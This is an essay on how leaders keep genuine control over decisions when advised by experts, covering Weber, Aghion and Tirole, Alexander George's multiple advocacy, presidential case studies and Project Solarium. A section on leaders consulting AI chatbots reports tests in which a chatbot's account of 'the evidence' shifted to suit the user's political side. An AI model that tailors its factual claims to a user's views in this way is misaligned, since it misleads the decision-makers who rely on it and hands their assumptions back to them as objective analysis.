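# Rival advisers and required options as safeguards of a leader's control, from presidents' cabinets to AI advisers

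## Choosing, ratifying and dependence on advisers

Heads of government, generals and chief executives of large companies decide many matters that other people understand far better. Those people gather the facts, work out the options and recommend one. The leader can approve or reject the recommendation but may still have very little influence on the outcome. To prevent this, leaders and their staffs have appointed advisers who disagree, set separate teams to argue for separate strategies, told someone to attack the favoured plan, or required every recommendation to come with alternatives. Leaders have now begun to consult AI systems too, and could set several AI advisers against one another for the same purpose.

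A leader *ratifies* a course when advisers have in effect already settled it, so that the leader's own judgement makes no difference to the result. Choosing requires more than that, and how much more needs to be defined early, because a safeguard fails if it produces lively argument but the leader still only ratifies the advisers' course.

### Weber's amateur

The German sociologist Max Weber gave the classic description of the problem in *Economy and Society*, published posthumously in 1922. A political master facing trained officials, Weber wrote, is always in the position of an amateur facing experts. He thought this was true of parliaments, elected presidents and kings, and most true of the absolute king, who knew only what his officials told him. A constitutional monarch at least heard public criticism of his officials. Weber's example was Frederick the Great of Prussia, whose decrees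 abolishing serfdom came to nothing because the officials who had to carry them out ignored them as an amateur's passing ideas.

Rulers resisted their dependence on experts by putting them into collegial bodies, councils whose members had to deliberate together, and by playing one expert off against another. On Weber's account, this cumbersome procedure was meant to give the ruler a full picture and some assurance that nobody was prompting him into arbitrary decisions. The ruler did not have to attend. Frederick's father, Frederick William I, almost never sat with his ministers' council and wrote his decisions in the margins of its submissions. Weber still expected such bodies to decline, because modern administration requires quick decisions and clear responsibility, and a single official in charge provides both.

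Four centuries earlier, Niccolò Machiavelli recommended in chapters 22 and 23 of *The Prince* that a ruler choose a few wise advisers, allow only them to tell him the truth freely, question them widely and then decide alone. He added that a prince who is not wise himself cannot be well advised, because several advisers will give him conflicting advice that he cannot reconcile, and a single very able one would soon take his state.

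### Formal and real authority

The modern terms for this problem come from the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole. Their paper *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what is decided.

Suppose a governor who cares about ports signs all fifty schemes that her roads department proposes each year. Her successor cares about villages instead, but he signs the same fifty, because neither governor knows anything about the schemes beyond what the department wrote in the file. Both could have refused any scheme, but the department decided which roads the province got.

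Neither governor has to be lazy or weak. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the leader finds out which projects are good with probability *E*, and the subordinate does so with probability *e*. An informed leader picks her own favourite. If only the subordinate is informed, the leader does best to approve whatever the subordinate proposes, as long as their interests are close enough. So the subordinate's choice goes through with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. If neither is informed, nothing gets built, because some projects would be disastrous and neither person can tell which.

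If *E* is 0.1 and *e* is 0.9, the subordinate's choice prevails 81% of the time, the leader's 10%, and nothing happens in the other 9%. If the leader's favourite project is worth 100 to her and the subordinate's favourite is worth 80 to her, she gets 74.8 on average (10 + 64.8) by approving proposals she cannot assess, and only 10 by refusing them. Ratifying is therefore the sensible policy, which is why urging leaders to be more assertive does so little. Finding out more for herself takes the leader's time and also weakens the subordinate's incentive to study the projects, because she substitutes her own choice more often. As a result, *e* falls as *E* rises.

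A department that knows its governor well, however, may drop every scheme she would have refused. She then signs everything it sends her, even though her wishes have shaped the whole list. An observer can therefore learn little about who is in control by counting vetoes.

### A working test of genuine choice

What matters is how the decision would have changed if the leader had been different. That gives a test with three parts:

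- The decision depends on the leader's judgement, so that a leader with other values or another reading of the facts would have decided otherwise.
- There are at least two options that the leader could actually carry out.
- The leader can say why the chosen option beats its best rival.

Harry Truman's recognition of Israel in May 1948 was clearly a choice, not a ratification of his advisers' decision. His secretary of state, George Marshall, argued strongly in the Oval Office for waiting, while a White House aide, Clark Clifford, argued for immediate recognition. Truman could have done either. A president with less sympathy for the Zionist cause would very probably have followed Marshall, and Truman knew exactly what he was rejecting because he had heard Marshall's case in person.

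A leader who accepts excellent advice every time, and is right to, is a hard case. Suppose a finance minister has taken a hundred recommendations from one adviser, with alternatives available each time, and none has gone badly. If the adviser works faithfully from her values, different values would have produced different recommendations, so in one sense the outcomes do depend on her. But the record of decisions looks the same whether she chose the plans or only ratified them. The difference lies in what she would have done if the adviser had recommended the runner-up instead. Her approvals were choices that happened to agree with the advice if she would have noticed that the plan was inferior, and ratifications if she would have signed it just as readily.

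The trusting minister fails the test because the only reason she can give for her choice is that the adviser has always been right. That is a good reason to trust the adviser, but it doesn't explain what makes the chosen plan better than its rival.

Patients ratify their surgeons' plans and are better off for it, and the minister too may get better results than her own judgement would have given her. The test measures control, which can be worth giving up. Deciding to delegate can itself be a genuine choice, if she had another adviser available and can say why she preferred this one. But she loses the means of noticing if the adviser's competence slips or its aims drift from hers, because the hundred-and-first recommendation will look to her exactly like the others.

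The word "best" is a weakness in the test. A leader can fluently compare two plans even if the favoured plan's author wrote both descriptions. The comparison counts only if she received the rival plan in the strongest form its supporters could give it.

### How leaders lose control

Control slips away by three routes, and the devices against it do not all guard the same one.

The most familiar problem is one-sided information, where the leader hears only the facts that favour one course, from people who all favour it. Most of the classic safeguards are meant to prevent this. The political scientist Alexander George designed multiple advocacy, a system of managed and balanced debate among advisers who favour different policies. A devil's advocate argues against a proposal whatever their own view, while an authentic dissenter argues against it out of conviction. To form a cabinet of rivals,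 the leader appoints people who already disagree.

A leader may also be well informed about the available options but have little control over the result, because the agenda-setter, who decides which options reach the leader, can largely determine the result by leaving others out. One safeguard is to assign different strategies to separate teams, so that each team has to develop an option the others would have dropped. Another is to require real alternatives with every recommendation.

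A leader may have full information and a full list of options and still be unable to tell which argument is better, like Machiavelli's unwise prince. None of the older devices directly addresses this problem, since they all present the leader with a disagreement and rely on the leader to resolve it. The nearest thing to a remedy is to have experts attack each other's reasoning, in the hope that a flaw is easier to recognise than to find. AI researchers have built on that hope in AI debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge who knows less than they do.

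### AI advice to leaders in late 2026

In the best-known case, President Donald Trump met Elon Musk in the Oval Office in December 2025 and spent hours asking Grok, the chatbot of Musk's AI company, about his presidency and legacy, according to an official who was present. *House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report* (Cortellessa, 2026) recounts the episode and the reaction of two senior Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia. Their letter of 28 October, published by House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026), cites reports that Trump asked how Venezuelans would respond to the capture of President Nicolás Maduro. Grok reportedly answered that many would probably celebrate. A few weeks after the meeting, US forces seized Maduro, exiled Venezuelans celebrated, and Trump reportedly concluded that Grok was "ingenious".

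The news agency AFP, in The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026), noted that no evidence had emerged that the chatbot determined the operation. Raskin and Garcia want the White House to keep every prompt and answer, from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as well as Grok, as presidential records, and they asked for a briefing by 11 November. An unnamed official told Politico that the administration preserves all the records the law requires. The transcripts would be useful because they would show whether Trump ever asked for the case against the raid, or for other ways of dealing with Maduro. But they could not show whether he would have ordered the raid anyway, which is the main question under the test above.

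The lawmakers also worry about whose interests Grok serves. They point to Musk's business in China, an ally of Maduro's government. The answer Grok reportedly gave hardly served China, but a leader who consults only one privately owned system cannot easily check its advice for that kind of slant.

A leader can depend on AI advice without personally using a chatbot. Raskin and Garcia cite CNN reporting that the US military prepared to intercept a Chinese ship based on an intelligence report about nuclear weapons components. Officials then discovered that the report's author had relied on a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. AFP cautioned that the episode does not establish that Grok played any role.

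South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, used a chatbot to defend a decision he had already made. He had the heads of two investigative agencies attend Cabinet meetings, and critics said this compromised the agencies' independence. On 21 October 2026 Lee posted answers from Google's Gemini under the heading "I asked Gemini", to the effect that the critics' position contradicted the law that puts the agencies under the president. Yi (2026), in *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics*, reports that opposition politicians promptly put their own questions to Gemini and published answers that supported them. One of them, Na Kyung-won, accused Lee of getting "a biased answer through a biased question." Lee's office replied that he had only checked legal facts and had not asked an AI how to govern. The distinction is reasonable, but it does not settle the complaint, because the person writing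 the prompt still chooses whether to ask if the law permits attendance or if attendance damages trust in the agencies.

Lee showed how he uses AI, but Trump declined to. When asked aboard Air Force One in September how he uses it, Trump answered, "Well, I don't want to tell you that" (Han, 2026, *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling*).

European ministers' use of chatbots is no easier to observe. AlgorithmWatch, the research and advocacy group behind *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, filed a freedom of information request for the prompts of Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger. His ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his capacity as minister. But Wildberger had told *Die Zeit* that he often spends one or two hours a day with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. He gives it loose thoughts, asks for a structure and two or three more ideas, reflects,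 and repeats this four or five times. This is much more active than signing off a recommendation, and he may well be choosing in the full sense, but the chatbot is also helping to write his list of options.

AlgorithmWatch ran small tests with prompts of the kind officials might write. In one, changing only whether the answer was for a centre-left or a centre-right German politician reversed which policy the "evidence most strongly supports", even though the prompt asked repeatedly for an evidence-based answer. The effect was not universal, and in some runs the chatbot flagged that the prompt was steering it. Still, the result shows how a decision can pass the dependence part of the test for a bad reason. The decision varies with the leader's values because the account of the facts has changed to fit them. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo gives the same warning about leaders in general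 in *What Happens When AI Is the President’s Advisor?* (2026), writing that AI may end up "handing them back their own assumptions with the authority of objective analysis".

These concerns matter because AI advice has become very good, at least in forecasting. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly runs contests between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points a question, a gap that chance could easily produce (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025 they had led by 20.03. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. But few presidents are professional forecasters, so a president advised by such a system is in the position of Weber's amateur and has good reason to accept its predictions.

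An obvious precaution is to ask more than one adviser. The AI ethics researcher Joanna Bryson writes in *Can a president consult an AI oracle?* (2026) that she tries several independent models for her own harder questions, preferably from different countries and knowledge bases. When a Korean journalist asked her how to tell a president in control from one endorsing a machine's conclusion, she answered that there is "no simple way to surveil for good use" and that powerful people need a network around them that holds them to account.

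Adding more advisers does not help by itself, however. When Metaculus pooled all 274 bots instead of the best ten, the team fell 12.08 points a question behind the professionals. Agreement among advisers can also mislead. In April 2025, observers found that the Trump administration's new tariff figures matched a formula that several chatbots offered as a fix for trade deficits but warned was far too simple. AlgorithmWatch concedes that nobody can prove the figures came from a chatbot. If they did, a second or third chatbot might well have given the same formula.

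## Multiple advocacy as Alexander George designed it

Alexander George saw the same weakness in human advisers. A president can have many advisers who disagree and still hear only one case, because the side with the larger staff or easier access to the Oval Office often wins before the argument reaches the president. In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (1972), George proposed that presidents deliberately manage the disagreement so that each serious option is competently argued in front of them. He returned to the design in a 1980 book, *Presidential Decisionmaking in Foreign Policy*.

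### How the system works

The president, or someone acting for the president, starts by checking that every option worth considering has an advocate. Departments favour options that suit them, and an option that suits no department may have nobody to argue for it. In that case, the president or the person acting for the president brings in an advocate from another part of the government or from outside it.

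The advocates also need to be fairly evenly matched. George listed five resources an adviser needs: standing, competence on the subject, information, analytical staff, and skill in bargaining and persuasion. Standing includes access to the president, responsibility for carrying out the policy, and the ability to find allies in Congress or the press. If one side lacks something important, the president should supply it, for instance by lending analysts to a weak department.

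Truman's later secretary of state, Dean Acheson, is an example of what happens otherwise. Acheson praised Truman for running meetings of the National Security Council (NSC), the president's forum for foreign and defence policy, rather like a court of law. George pointed out that this suited Acheson well, because Truman relied on his expertise in foreign affairs. Acheson thought much less of the looser committee that John F. Kennedy used during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, where he had less influence.

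The president also has to listen to the advocates, question them and then decide. Dwight Eisenhower's rule, quoted in *Presidential Decision Making* (Pfiffner, 2005), was to gather everyone with some responsibility for the matter "and listen to them debate". A president who pays attention can sometimes reopen a question that the advisers have closed. Joe Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told an audience in 2022 that officials would bring Biden a consensus recommendation and he would question a premise they had barely discussed (Defense One, 2022). Sullivan was praising his own boss, so this is weak evidence. George doubted that leaders could play this part adequately themselves, and he thought the group needed a "generalist" willing to ask experts the naive questions that they avoid asking one another.

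Advocates need time to prepare and to answer each other. George conceded that an international crisis strains the system just when a president most needs it.

Finally, someone has to keep the debate fair and complete. George gave this job to the Special Assistant for National Security Affairs, now known as the national security adviser, and called the role the custodian. *The National Security Advisor and Staff* (Burke, 2024) lists the custodian's six tasks in George's 1980 version: balancing the advisers' resources, strengthening the weaker advocates, bringing in new people to argue for unpopular options, opening extra channels of information, arranging independent checks of a plan's premises, and watching the process for signs of trouble.

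### The nine malfunctions

George worked out what the custodian should watch for by studying American decisions about commitment, intervention and escalation. He called the faults "malfunctions", meaning points at which the process failed to do some part of what a rational decision requires. A malfunction is a fault in how people reached the decision, whatever happened afterwards. He identified nine:

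1. The president and the advisers agree too quickly on what the problem is and how to respond. When North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, Truman's circle defined the situation in a way that left resistance as the only course under consideration.
2. The advisers argue in front of the president, but their argument leaves out relevant options or readings of the situation.
3. Nobody speaks for an unpopular option.
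4. The advisers settle their differences without the president's knowledge and arrive with a unanimous recommendation.
5. The advisers privately agree that the president must face a hard decision, and none of them raises it. George's case is General Douglas MacArthur's advance towards the Chinese border in November 1950.
6. The president depends on a single channel of information. Washington tried to develop a second source on the Dominican Republic only on 29 April 1965, after Lyndon Johnson had already decided to send troops.
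7. Only the supporters of a plan have tested its key assumptions. The Central Intelligence Agency planned the 1961 landing of Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs and also judged its chances.
8. The president asks for opinions on a course he already prefers, hears an objection, and does not have a qualified group examine it.
9. The president is impressed that the advisers agree but does not find out how firm the agreement is, how they reached it, or whether it is justified. The Bay of Pigs is an example of this too.

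Several of these faults lead to poor decisions that are still the president's own. If Truman misread the Korean invasion, so did everyone else in the room. When advisers settle their differences privately, however, the president only ratifies their decision. The real argument has already ended in a victory for one side or a compromise. The president then sees a single plan with every signature on it, much like the file each governor saw in the earlier example of the roads department.

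A president can lose options without anyone plotting to hide them. In the Federation of American Scientists' *The National Security Council's Decision-Making Process* (2013), a veteran of Barack Obama's NSC staff describes how review by many agencies tends to remove options that depart from existing policy or demand real concessions from a department. The president then never learns that those options existed.

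Accounts differ on how far Truman's advisers withheld their fears in the MacArthur case. The political scientist Richard Neustadt described advisers who dreaded a Chinese attack and left it to one another to tell Truman. Acheson and General J. Lawton Collins, the army's chief of staff, later qualified that account. George thought that the advisers' alarm had peaked around 9 November and then faded as the Chinese forces broke contact, so that by 21 November Acheson was fairly optimistic. Days later the Chinese launched an all-out offensive. Some of the apparent silence was probably a change of mind, and a custodian can't make advisers report a fear they no longer have.

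### Why the custodian must not take sides

George wanted the custodian not to advise the president on policy, defend existing policies in public, guard the president's personal political interests, or carry out decisions. He expected each of these jobs to conflict with the custodian's role.

The reasons are easy to infer. An official who controls the agenda and favours one policy can keep its rivals off it. One who defends a policy on television ties their reputation to it, and will be slow to arrange a hearing for its critics. One who guards the president's power may withhold an option because it would lose votes, a judgement the president ought to make. An official who runs an operation needs someone else to ask whether it is working.

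Robert Cutler, a Boston banker who served Eisenhower, came closest to the model. He chaired the Planning Board, a group of departmental officials who prepared papers for the NSC. Any member could have a disagreement included in a report to the Council "in his own words". Cutler briefed Eisenhower on the agenda the afternoon before the meeting, kept the discussion on track, and generally did not offer his own opinions.

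McGeorge Bundy, who held the post under Kennedy and Johnson, worked differently. He and Kennedy abolished the Planning Board, which they considered too bureaucratic. According to Burke, the secret tapes of the missile crisis meetings show Bundy mostly arguing for his own views and seldom testing other people's. In 1964 and 1965 he urged Johnson to look harder at the options on Vietnam, but his memos sometimes favoured the options he preferred.

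Even when a custodian does the job well, it can be hard to tell whether he is neutral. In 1964 State Department officials were pushing the Multilateral Force, a proposed fleet of nuclear-armed ships with crews from several NATO countries. Bundy intervened before Johnson had committed himself, and Johnson let the plan drop. The journalist Philip Geyelin presented Bundy as a neutral guardian of the president's choices. Other writers, whom George also cites, thought Bundy had secretly opposed the fleet and waited for the right time to act. Johnson got a real choice either way, but he could hardly have known whether Bundy was also steering him. A president in that position has to take the custodian's neutrality on trust.

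The danger of letting the custodian run operations became clear in the 1980s, when Ronald Reagan's NSC staff took direct control of secret arms sales to Iran. The Tower Commission, which investigated the affair, found that the NSC's senior members had reviewed the project too rarely and that nobody had regularly evaluated its progress.

Former national security advisers mostly think George was too strict about keeping the custodian from advocating. Brent Scowcroft, who served Gerald Ford and George H. W. Bush, told Burke that colleagues expect the adviser to have views, as long as stating them does not put theirs at a disadvantage. Anthony Lake pushed hard for his own plan to end the war in Bosnia in 1995, and said he made sure Bill Clinton also had everyone else's position. Both men were judging their own conduct, but a custodian who discloses a view may be safer than one who conceals it,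 because the president can then allow for it.

### Between central control and bargaining

George contrasted his design with two alternatives. One was centralised management, of the kind that Richard Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, introduced in 1969. White House staff commissioned studies from the departments, collected the options and reviewed them at a senior level. This approach gives the president a broad view without having to settle quarrels between departments, but the staff who organise the analysis can neutralise disagreements that the president would have learned from. Critics of the Nixon system complained of "straw man" options, which staff included only so that the president would reject them.

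Central control had some successes. I. M. Destler, a scholar of foreign policy organisation, credited Nixon's system of studies with an important part in the president's decision to renounce biological weapons. Only the army really wanted them, but neither the secretary of defence nor the secretary of state would take the political risk of recommending a change, so the departments would not have debated the issue on their own.

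The other alternative was to let the departments bargain. The political scientist Charles Lindblom had argued that many participants, each adjusting to the others' moves, could produce sensible policy without anyone analysing the whole problem. He called this partisan mutual adjustment, and in some forms of it the participants never communicate. George accepted that competing interests bring out information, but he worried that the participants with the most bargaining power might not be the best informed. A department can win because it controls the budget or has friends in Congress, and the president then receives whatever compromise results.

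Multiple advocacy combines the two. The departments argue for their own conflicting views, as they would in bargaining, while the White House sets the rules for the debate, strengthens the weaker side and leaves the decision to the president.

George had some experimental support for the idea that conflict is useful. The economist Joseph Bower set up 58 simulated investment committees, each with three Harvard business students. Members had the same goals in some committees and different goals in others. Conflict helped the groups work on the problem but could stop them reaching agreement. But Bower's groups had to decide unanimously or by majority vote, and none had a leader who listened and then chose, as a president does. George's design depends on his guess that such a leader might keep the benefits of conflict without the deadlock.

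### Destler's objections

In *Comment* (1972), a reply in the same issue of the *American Political Science Review*, Destler doubted that the custodian would have enough power to do the job. He wrote that George had defined the role carefully but had paid very little attention to how its occupant would get the leverage to play it. Cutler's example did not ease this doubt, because he seems to have had far less influence than George's custodian would need.

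George forbids the custodian to give the president advice, which creates a serious problem. A custodian has to tell a secretary of defence that his paper is inadequate, or that a junior official will argue against him. The secretary will accept this only from somebody who has the president's confidence, and officials usually win that confidence by giving advice the president values. Cutler was neutral but weak, and Bundy, who had more power, was an advocate. Burke adds that no national security adviser, even under Eisenhower, took on all six of George's tasks.

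Another drawback of multiple advocacy is the time it takes. A full debate occupies the president and every senior adviser involved for hours, and a president faces too many issues to hold one on each.

Destler was also concerned with what happens after the decision, when advisers who lost the debate go back to running their departments. Kissinger complained in 1970 that he had to spend considerable time making sure presidential orders were carried out "in the spirit the President intended". General George Marshall had told Cutler in 1953 that policy was 10% planning and 90% carrying it into effect. Open debate can make carrying out policy harder. Destler quoted Kennedy's aide Theodore Sorensen, who observed that a president choosing between pieces of advice is also choosing between advisers, and will be slow to overrule a cabinet officer whose prestige is at stake. The adviser who must carry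 out the policy therefore starts the debate with an advantage that no custodian can remove.

Weber's story of Frederick the Great's failed decrees is an older version of this objection. One newer version dates from Donald Trump's first term, when Good Authority (2018), a political science site, distinguished between advisers who give a president one-sided information and advisers who take away a policy he has already chosen. Multiple advocacy defends against one-sided information but does very little to stop advisers from taking away a chosen policy.

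George wrote a rejoinder to Destler, but the notes to his original article already contain the most useful answer. There he judged a decision's effectiveness by its quality, its acceptance by the people who must carry it out, and the time it takes. These aims conflict, and he agreed that quality should weigh most heavily in strategic decisions that cannot be reversed. On that view, a president should save the full procedure for decisions like going to war, where a few extra days of argument do little harm. This answers the objection about time fairly well. It helps less with execution, since a reluctant department can wreck a very good decision. The custodian has only as much leverage as the president chooses to lend, so the system cannot protect a president who does not want it.

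Destler later moved some way towards the practitioners' view. He accepted that the national security adviser could give discreet advice in moderation, but still ruled out strong and visible advocacy, except for priorities the president had already set.

### What the evidence shows

The best-known test, Burke and Greenstein's 1989 book *How Presidents Test Reality*, compares two presidents who faced the same question. Eisenhower refused to intervene in Indochina in 1954, when a French garrison was besieged at Dien Bien Phu, and Johnson escalated in Vietnam in 1965. For each decision, the book first recounts events from the record, then analyses how the president and his advisers handled it. Eisenhower drew out conflicting views and weighed them openly, while Johnson tended to narrow his options and discourage debate, although he never shut off disagreement altogether. Burke and Greenstein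 concluded that honest brokerage, their name for the custodian's fair handling of views, had helped in 1954 and was notably absent in 1965.

The two situations differed in more than procedure, though. Johnson had about 23,000 Americans in South Vietnam before he escalated and, by some accounts, had told his advisers that he did not intend to lose the country. Eisenhower had no comparable commitment. Haney (2005), in *Foreign-Policy Advising*, points out that Burke and Greenstein themselves give weight to the presidents' styles and the political climate.

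The process in 1954 was also less impressive than it sounds. General Matthew Ridgway, the army's chief of staff, prepared a detailed study opposing intervention, but he seems to have submitted it formally only after Eisenhower had decided. George called the debate unusually vigorous and effective, but added that none of the participants had an adequate analytical basis for what they said. If that's right, Eisenhower may have avoided the war because he was already wary of it.

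A poor process can also be the result of a decision rather than its cause, because a president who has already made up his mind has less use for debate. Early in Johnson's presidency, the director of central intelligence, John McCone, recorded that Johnson wanted "no more divisions of opinion, no more bickering". In such cases, a better process might not have changed the decision.

In his 1988 doctoral thesis, *The multiple advocacy strategy and the role of the custodian*, Moens tested the design on the first two years of Jimmy Carter's presidency because its procedures came close to George's model. He followed the decisions on the proposal for deep cuts in nuclear arsenals, the war in the Horn of Africa, the opening of full relations with China, and the fall of the Shah of Iran. When Carter's advisers did not differ widely in their opinions, the system produced no real range of options.

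This finding is a more serious objection than any of Destler's. George's procedure gives each side of a disagreement a fair hearing, but it cannot create disagreement among people who think alike. Moens found that the custodian could improve matters in such cases by joining the debate, which George prohibited. Moens also thought the bans on diplomacy and public speaking were too strict. He mainly advised presidents to insist on a reasonable range of opinion when they appoint advisers.

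The Carter system still broke down. Moens, in *Foreign Policy Under Carter* (1990), traces how Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, turned from a broker into an advocate. Moens blames the breakdown on Brzezinski's disregard for open participation and the free flow of information, not on advocacy itself. He acknowledges that four decisions under one president are a narrow base for any of these amendments.

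Other researchers have scored many cases at once. In 1987, Gregory Herek, Irving Janis and Paul Huth examined 19 international crises from Truman to Nixon and found that policies were more likely to fail when the decision-making had more defects. In 2010, Schafer and Crichlow's *Groupthink Versus High-Quality Decision Making in International Relations* extended the approach to 39 foreign policy cases across nine administrations, combining statistics with case studies. Their earlier study, *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making*, covered 31 decisions between 1975 and 1993. It scored the group's stress, time pressure, structure and handling of information, and compared these with the effects on national interests and the level of international conflict. Both studies found that the process made a measurable difference to outcomes.

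A correlation over 39 cases is better evidence than a persuasive account of two, but it has some of the same problems. Everyone who scores these cases, and every historian they rely on, knows how the episode ended, so a hurried meeting looks reckless if disaster followed and decisive if success did. Another problem is that the decisions with the fewest defects came from the Eisenhower administration, as Burke notes of both the nineteen-crisis study and a later study of ten cases. The reason could be Cutler's Planning Board, but it could equally be Eisenhower himself, who had spent the Second World War managing quarrelsome allied generals. Nobody can assign advisory systems to presidents at random, and there have been too few presidents to average out their differences.

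George and Eric Stern reviewed thirty years of research in *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making* (2002). They concluded that practices associated with multiple advocacy had improved policy-making and uncovered avoidable errors, but that governments had applied the system so unevenly that it was hard to evaluate. Their conclusion seems fair, even though George had invented the system.

### A bad process that left the president in charge

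The decision to invade Iraq in 2003 is usually described as a failure of process, and it was one by Alexander George's standards. George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, later wrote that he knew of no serious debate within the administration about whether the Iraqi threat was imminent, and the absence of such debate is a malfunction on any reading of the list.

Pfiffner compared the invasion of Iraq with George W. Bush's response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. He argued that almost any president would have reassured the country and struck al-Qaeda in Afghanistan, but that a different president, particularly Al Gore, would have been much less likely to invade Iraq. Bush went to war despite serious reservations from his secretary of state, Colin Powell, many army officers, allied governments, and his father's advisers Scowcroft and James Baker. Pfiffner attributes this largely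 to Bush's political will and skill.

So the Iraq decision does well on the part of the test that asks whether a different leader would have decided otherwise. Bush could also have decided not to invade. But he never got a proper hearing of the best case against the invasion, so it is doubtful that he could have said why his choice was better than the strongest alternative. The 1954 decision does better on that point, though perhaps no better on whether a different leader would have decided otherwise. Almost all the research on multiple advocacy measures the quality of decisions, not control. Schafer and Crichlow can relate a good process to the national interest, but nobody has scored their 39 cases for whether a president with different values would have decided differently.

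Multiple advocacy helps a leader keep control mainly by protecting against hidden agreement among advisers. A custodian who does the job tells the leader when a unanimous paper was a compromise, finds someone to defend the option that was dropped, and has an outsider check the plan's premises. These steps make it more likely that the leader's own judgement will matter, but the leader must still be able to follow the argument and trust whoever arranged it.

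### What AI advisers would change

An AI panel, in which several AI systems advise on the same decision, would easily meet some of George's conditions. Resources are easy to equalise because each system can have the same documents, computing budget and number of pages, and none has more staff or closer personal access to the president. Sorensen's worry largely disappears too, since a chatbot has no department to run and no prestige for the leader to protect. But the companies behind the systems do have interests, as lawmakers pointed out in their letter about Grok.

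Time is nearly as easy to provide. AI advisers can prepare and answer one another's arguments in minutes, at any hour, even in a crisis. The leader still has to read the result, and four briefs take longer to read than one. The scarce resource would then be the leader's attention, whereas Destler considered the time of a whole cabinet.

The problem Moens found is much harder to solve. If the AI systems hold the same view, giving them equal resources gets the leader the same recommendation several times in different words. Moens's remedy was to appoint people whose views really differ, but it is far from obvious how a leader would find out whether the views of AI systems do.

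An AI panel also needs a custodian, such as a chief of staff or another AI system that summarises the advice, to choose the systems, word the question and decide what the leader reads. The custodian needs very little standing to do this, which removes the difficulty Destler raised about leverage but creates another that George would have liked even less. Cutler had to manage department heads who could complain to Eisenhower if he left out their views. An AI adviser will not ordinarily complain if its answer never reaches the leader, so an aide who drops it runs much less risk of being caught.

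## Separate teams with assigned strategies: Project Solarium and Team B

When advisers think alike, as Carter's sometimes did, a leader can create disagreement by giving separate teams one strategy each to work out in full and defend before the leader. Dwight Eisenhower ran the best-known exercise of this kind, Project Solarium, in the summer of 1953. The State Department has published many of the project's working papers in its documentary series, *Foreign Relations of the United States*.

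### Setting up the teams

The project took its name from the White House sunroom, where Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, argued about the Soviet Union on 8 May 1953. Dulles thought time was on the Soviet side. He wanted to warn Moscow that a further advance could mean general war, and to push back communism's existing gains. Eisenhower doubted that time favored the Soviets. He had just won an election by attacking containment, Harry Truman's policy of stopping Soviet expansion without trying to reverse it, but he privately thought some version of it could work. Eisenhower called for a study of the alternatives rather than overruling Dulles, as Hudson (2023) recounts in *Solarium at 70*, a survey of seventy years of writing about the exercise.

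Eisenhower did not write the teams' terms himself. Cutler, his national security assistant, recalled that Dulles sketched the three alternatives and that two other officials proposed the teams. A panel of experts then drafted detailed instructions for each team. In *Project Solarium*, Smith, Clayton and Bray (2025) quote Cutler's request that the teams consider everything that goes into "planning a major campaign", including forces, casualties, costs, timetables, relations with allies and the action Congress would have to take.

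A staffing plan attached to Eisenhower's *Memorandum by the President to the Secretary of State* (1953) assigned people to strategies. George Kennan, the diplomat who had devised containment, would lead Task Force A, which had to defend it. The planners first wanted Philip Mosely, a Russia scholar at Columbia University, to lead Task Force B and John McCloy, a lawyer and former diplomat, to lead Task Force C. By July, Major General James McCormack, an expert on atomic weapons, was leading B, with Mosely as a member. Vice Admiral Richard Conolly, an alternate on the first list, was leading C. Eisenhower approved the list and, by Cutler's account, suggested some of the names.

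Each team had seven members, mostly officers and officials. They worked for about six weeks at the National War College in Washington, under the cover story that they were reviewing national security education. All three teams received the same core documents, and the plan called for briefings from the NSC staff, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the State Department.

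The Solarium teams knew what their rivals were arguing well before they presented to Eisenhower. The 1953 plan called for "frequent plenary sessions" at which the teams would exchange ideas, and *United States National Security Policy*, in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, lists notes from the first session, on 26 June. Smith and her co-authors therefore overstate the separation when they write that the teams worked independently until they first rehearsed their arguments.

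### Containment, a declared line and rollback

The NSC's executive secretary, James Lay, later circulated summaries that representatives of each team had approved. Lay's *Memorandum to the National Security Council by the Executive Secretary* (1953) gives each team's instructions and its answer, so readers can see how far the answer departed from the instructions.

Kennan's team had to assume that time could be made to work for the West. It argued that a strong and prosperous group of free nations would eventually make Soviet rule look like a failure, so the United States should keep its forces steady for ten years or more and avoid policies that made war seem inevitable. It proposed negotiating the reunification of Germany, with foreign troops withdrawing or at least pulling back to coastal enclaves. It estimated the cost at not much less than $40 billion a year, more than the administration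 planned to spend.

McCormack's team had to draw a line around the Soviet bloc and threaten general war if Soviet or satellite forces crossed it. The team looked for a shorter line, enclosing only what American security strictly required, but could not find one that kept the allies and bases the United States needed, so it put the line along the bloc's existing borders. It argued mainly that small wars at the edges were expensive and exhausting, and that an unmistakable threat, made believable by a joint resolution of Congress, would prevent them. A communist takeover from within a country did not count as crossing the line, so the team asked only for freedom of action in that case. It presented the line as a support for existing policy and said it could accept many of the other two teams' recommendations.

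Conolly's team had to develop a strategy for weakening the Soviet bloc and stirring up resistance inside it. The team argued that time was working against the West, because within about five years the Soviet Union would be able to deal the United States a destructive blow. Its plan included a blockade of China, a Chinese Nationalist attack on the island of Hainan, a large expansion of covert action and, if the fighting in Korea resumed, the use of atomic weapons there. Spending would rise to about $60 billion a year, then fall below $45 billion by 1958. The team expected the allies to object, and proposed revealing the plan to them gradually, as successes came.

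Teams A and C disagreed mainly on a question of fact about the Soviet Union. Conolly's Team C said the country would not fall apart by itself and "must and can be shaken apart". Kennan's Team A saw signs that it was already changing, and asked what the United States, if it won a war, would put in place of the Soviet government.

All three teams thought the economy could bear the cost of what they proposed. None was assigned to argue for a cheaper defence, although Eisenhower's treasury secretary and budget director were pressing for one.

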